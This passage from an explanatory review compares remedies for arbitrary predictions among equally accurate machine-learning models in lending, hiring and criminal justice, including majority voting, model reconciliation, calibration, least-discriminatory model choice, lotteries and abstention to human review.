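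They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody thought about, from a random one, which someone deliberately left to chance. To restore the justification, a developer can write down what an acceptable model must do besides being accurate, discard the models that fail, and document how the system will settle any remaining disagreement. They suggest a majority vote, a randomly drawn model for each case, or one randomly drawn model for all cases. Abstention would fit this scheme but isn't required. Cooper and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that when the models are evenly split, the training process doesn't provide enough confidence to justify either label, and that a majority vote doesn't change this.

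Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that a single arbitrary decision normally wrongs anyone. They consider what a loan applicant might mean by complaining that a decision was arbitrary, and conclude that the most plausible meaning is that the lender used a tool that serves the lender's aims badly. That would wrong the applicant only if lenders owed applicants a duty to be good at making money, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. They allow some exceptions. For example, criminal courts owe defendants accuracy, and an employer that has announced its criteria may have to follow them.

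Creel and Hellman's main concern is exclusion on a large scale. Suppose ten candidates are qualified for a type of job. One screening program selects all of them except Juan, and an equally accurate program selects all except Alice. A single employer that uses the first program does not wrong Juan. But if every employer uses it, Juan is shut out of a whole line of work. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary tool's output does not justify it. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend keeping several good models and drawing one at random for each decision. Having employers buy from different suppliers may not prevent the exclusion, because Ganesh and colleagues note that decisions can converge even when systems share only some components.

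Suppose an applicant approaches five lenders, and 46% of equally good models would refuse that applicant. The chance that all five lenders refuse is 46% if they share one randomly chosen model, but about 2% if each lender independently draws its own.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that such reasoning rests on an unstated assumption that there are more openings when the algorithms differ. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one either way. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires its next choice, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. This reply seems stronger for jobs than for loans, since a lender may be able to approve everyone who meets its standard.

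The two views have different implications for abstention. If the problem is a lack of justification, abstention is reasonable whenever nothing supports one label over the other. If the problem is large-scale exclusion, a lone lender has no need to abstain. Abstention could even cause such exclusion if many lenders abstained on the same people and then refused them all, and it would reduce exclusion only if reviewers at different lenders reached different conclusions. Both views treat arbitrariness in criminal justice as a serious concern.

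### Majority voting without abstention

Suppose 101 models vote on a loan applicant, and 55 predict repayment while 46 predict default. The applicant's self-consistency is 0.499, about as low as it can be. A rule that requires self-consistency of at least 0.75 would abstain, and so would the statistical test used by selective ensembles, because the p-value is about 0.43.

With 55 of 101 models in favor, a majority vote would approve the loan. If the same share of all the models that the training process could produce would approve it, the majority in another set of 101 would refuse it about 18% of the time. Using roughly 700 models would reduce that chance to 1%, so a lender can make the decision reproducible by paying for more computation. But 46% of the models would still disagree with it.

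Voting is attractive because nobody has to wait for a reviewer, and it removed most of the inconsistency in the selective-ensemble experiments by itself.

Voting can also reduce the need for abstention. Cooper and colleagues tested a two-stage method in which each voter is a majority vote of several models, and the system abstains if these combined voters disagree too much. On Adult, this method abstained less often than ordinary voting with abstention, and at more equal rates for men and women. But many of the additional predictions were wrong, so its error on predicted cases was 14%, higher than the ordinary method's 8% though lower than the 17% for single random forests.

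If all lenders adopted the same majority vote, an applicant whom 55 of the 101 models would refuse could be refused everywhere. Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest that private lenders might each draw their own model instead. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that sharing one algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each member alone. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared ensemble built from everyone's models could do at least as well as the separate models, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

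### Reconciling the models

A developer can correct the models that disagree instead of outvoting them. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose three methods for this in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well. All three methods use validation data, records with known outcomes held back from training.

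- **Outlier correction** finds records whose outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction. It flips the outcome in the training data and replaces it with the average prediction in the validation data.
- **Local patching** looks at the validation records most similar to a new case. If a model's errors on them mostly point in one direction, the method shifts the model's score for the new case to compensate.
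- **Pairwise reconciliation** takes the two models that disagree most and finds the validation cases on which one gives clearly higher scores than the other. It then corrects whichever model predicted those outcomes worse, and repeats the process with other pairs.

For example, suppose two models disagree about 40 borrowers. One gives each of them a 60% chance of repaying, and the other gives each a 40% chance. 22 of them (55%) repaid. The second model did worse, so the method moves its score part of the way towards the actual repayment rate and part of the way towards the average of all the models' scores. If that average is 50% and both targets have equal weight, the score rises from 40% to 52.5%, and the model now predicts repayment.

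The researchers tested the methods on 25 models of several kinds, using COMPAS and three US census tasks, including Adult. The table shows how the methods changed accuracy and disagreement among the models, compared with averaging the models' original scores.

| Dataset | Local patching | Pairwise reconciliation | All three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Disagreement −40%, accuracy −0.5% | Disagreement −99.7%, accuracy +0.3% | Disagreement −99%, accuracy +0.3% |
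| COMPAS | Disagreement −19%, accuracy −1.8% | Disagreement −99.8%, accuracy −0.7% | Disagreement −99%, accuracy −0.7% |
| Residential mobility | Disagreement −21%, accuracy −0.8% | Disagreement −91%, accuracy +1.0% | Disagreement −88%, accuracy +0.9% |
| Travel time | Disagreement −22%, accuracy −4.2% | Disagreement −96%, accuracy +2.6% | Disagreement −96%, accuracy +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation accounted for nearly all of the reduction in disagreement. Outlier correction did not consistently reduce disagreement by itself, and it is hard to defend when the recorded outcomes are correct. A borrower who defaulted unexpectedly is evidence of how unpredictable borrowers are, and changing the recorded outcome hides that evidence.

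These results are less conclusive for someone near the decision threshold. The measure counts a disagreement only when two models' scores differ by more than 0.05, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as agreement even though they lead to opposite decisions. It also compares the corrected models within one run, not the final answers of separate runs. In the example, if 18 of the 40 borrowers had repaid instead of 22, the method would have corrected the other model, and both models would have predicted default. A new validation sample could easily change the count by that much, so reconciliation may move the arbitrariness from the training data to the validation data.

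### Improving calibration

Calibration adjusts a model's scores to match how often outcomes occur. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, tested whether it also makes models agree. For each of nine credit datasets, Cavus trained up to 20 models, kept those close to the best one, and applied three standard calibration methods. Cavus measured how often the other models labeled a person differently from the best model.

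On average across the datasets, calibration reduced this disagreement from 6.2% to about 2% for people with the more common outcome, and from 13.8% to between 8% and 10% for people with the rarer one. It worked where the original scores were poorly calibrated. On German Credit and another small dataset, where the scores were already good, calibration made both the scores and the agreement worse. Those datasets had only 200 to 264 records for calibration, and Cavus thinks the more flexible methods fitted chance patterns in them. Cavus also warns that a lender could pick whichever calibration method gives the answer it wants about a contested applicant.

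Calibration would not necessarily remove the 55–46 split between the models, since well-calibrated models can still disagree. If the applicant's true chance of repaying is close to 50%, better calibration might move more of the scores close to the threshold.

### Collecting more data or building a better model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas prove that models' predictions must converge as their error approaches the lowest possible, provided that outcomes are more predictable than coin tosses. Most real models are far from that point. Developers often improve accuracy by using more flexible models, which can vary more between training runs. In the medical-imaging experiments, however, larger and more accurate networks were also more stable.

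More records of the same kind may do little for a borderline applicant. Suppose the applicant's scores average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.09, which would split the predictions about 54–46. If the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of records, four times as many records would raise the majority to 59%. A hundred times as many would raise it to 87%, just enough for a self-consistency of 0.75. The prediction would then be stable, but if the score of 0.51 is right, it would still be wrong 49% of the time. Cooper and colleagues' random forests also abstained often on New York mortgage applications, even though that dataset has more than 244,000 records.

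New kinds of information, such as recent bank statements, are more likely to move this applicant's score well away from the threshold.

### Choosing the least discriminatory model

Models of equal accuracy can treat groups very differently, so a developer can choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. Singh and Castillo note that a model picked at random from an equally accurate set may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that US lending law in 2022 pressured lenders to look for that model. Under the official commentary, a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group if a less harmful one would meet the lender's business need equally well.

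This remedy addresses unfairness between groups, not instability. The applicant gets the chosen model's label, which could be approval or refusal. A refused applicant could still point to other models that would have approved the loan, but the lender would have a reason other than accuracy for its choice of model. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite, argues that nobody is entitled to a particular model's prediction.

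A developer can combine this remedy with voting or abstention by first discarding the models with large gaps between groups. If 40 of the 101 models remained and 34 of them predicted repayment, the applicant would have a clear majority. But the developer must set the fairness criterion beforehand, or it could choose whichever one produces the result it wants. Corrections that reduce these gaps can also make individual predictions less stable, so the vote has to come after any such correction.

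### Lotteries for scarce goods

If there are more deserving people than places, someone with a good claim will go without. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that fairness requires giving such people a chance. A stronger claim should bring a better chance, but a slightly weaker one should still bring some chance.

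One proposed method uses disagreement between models directly to allocate a limited number of places. Each model selects as many people as there are places. Anyone selected by every model gets a place, and a lottery allocates the remaining places, weighted by the share of models that selected each person.

They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, using 11 models of each type to select the 25% of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. With random forests, the lottery decided 32% of the places. The share of selected people who did stay unemployed that long fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With decision trees, which disagreed more, the lottery decided 74% of the places and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

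If a lender had money for a fixed number of loans and 55 of 101 models selected the applicant, the applicant's chance in such a lottery would be about 54%. If the lender can lend to everyone who qualifies, the argument from scarcity doesn't apply. Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately rather than compare defendants' claims. Public opinion is another obstacle, since respondents in the survey by Meyer and colleagues strongly opposed randomising outcomes.

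### What each remedy means for the applicant

The table assumes that 55 in 101 is the true share of possible models that would approve the loan.

| Remedy | Result | Same result if repeated? | Reason the lender could give | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen arbitrarily | Approval or refusal | About half the time | The model is as accurate as any other | Applicants it happens to refuse |
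| Majority vote of 101 models | Approval | About 82% of the time | Most models predicted repayment | The lender, for computation |
| Reconciliation | Depends on similar borrowers | Not tested | The corrected models had done worse on similar borrowers | The lender, which needs spare records |
| Calibration | Possibly another close split | Not assured | The scores match real repayment rates | The lender, or applicants if the data are too few |
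| More data | Possibly another close split | More often | The decision rests on better evidence | The lender, and applicants who give up privacy |
| Least discriminatory model | That model's label | Only if a new search finds a similar model | The model treats groups more equally | Applicants whom other models would have approved |
| Lottery | A chance of about 54% | No, by design | Each claim received a fair chance | Losers with slightly stronger claims |
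| Abstention below 0.75 | A reviewer decides | The abstention almost always, the decision perhaps not | The reviewer's own reasons | The applicant, who waits, and the lender, which pays the reviewer |

### When abstention is the better choice

Abstention makes most sense when the second decision-maker is better than the models on the unstable cases. To do better on the applicant in the table, the reviewer would probably need information that the models lack. Lockfisch and colleagues found that sending unstable medical images to human review removed the measurable disagreement, but they did not study whether patients fared better.

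The delay must also be tolerable, and the unstable cases must be few enough to review properly. A lender could probably manage an abstention rate of 2.4%, like that of the larger selective ensembles on Adult. With random forests on COMPAS, requiring a self-consistency of at least 0.75 would leave about half the defendants without a prediction. A developer in that position should first look for a more stable model.

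If no one reviews the withheld cases, abstention just replaces the prediction with a default outcome. A majority vote among the models uses the evidence, and a lottery may be fairer if the good is scarce. A vote also suits urgent decisions, such as those in an emergency department, where a second opinion could come too late for the patient. If such a vote is close, it may be better to choose the action whose mistakes do less harm.

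The choice is harder when instability is concentrated in one group. Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining unevenly is better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. Their argument is persuasive if reviewers judge the group's cases better than the classifier does and the wait is short. Otherwise, the developer should first try to make the group's predictions more stable, for instance by collecting more informative records about its members or using two-stage voting, and abstain only on the cases that remain unstable.
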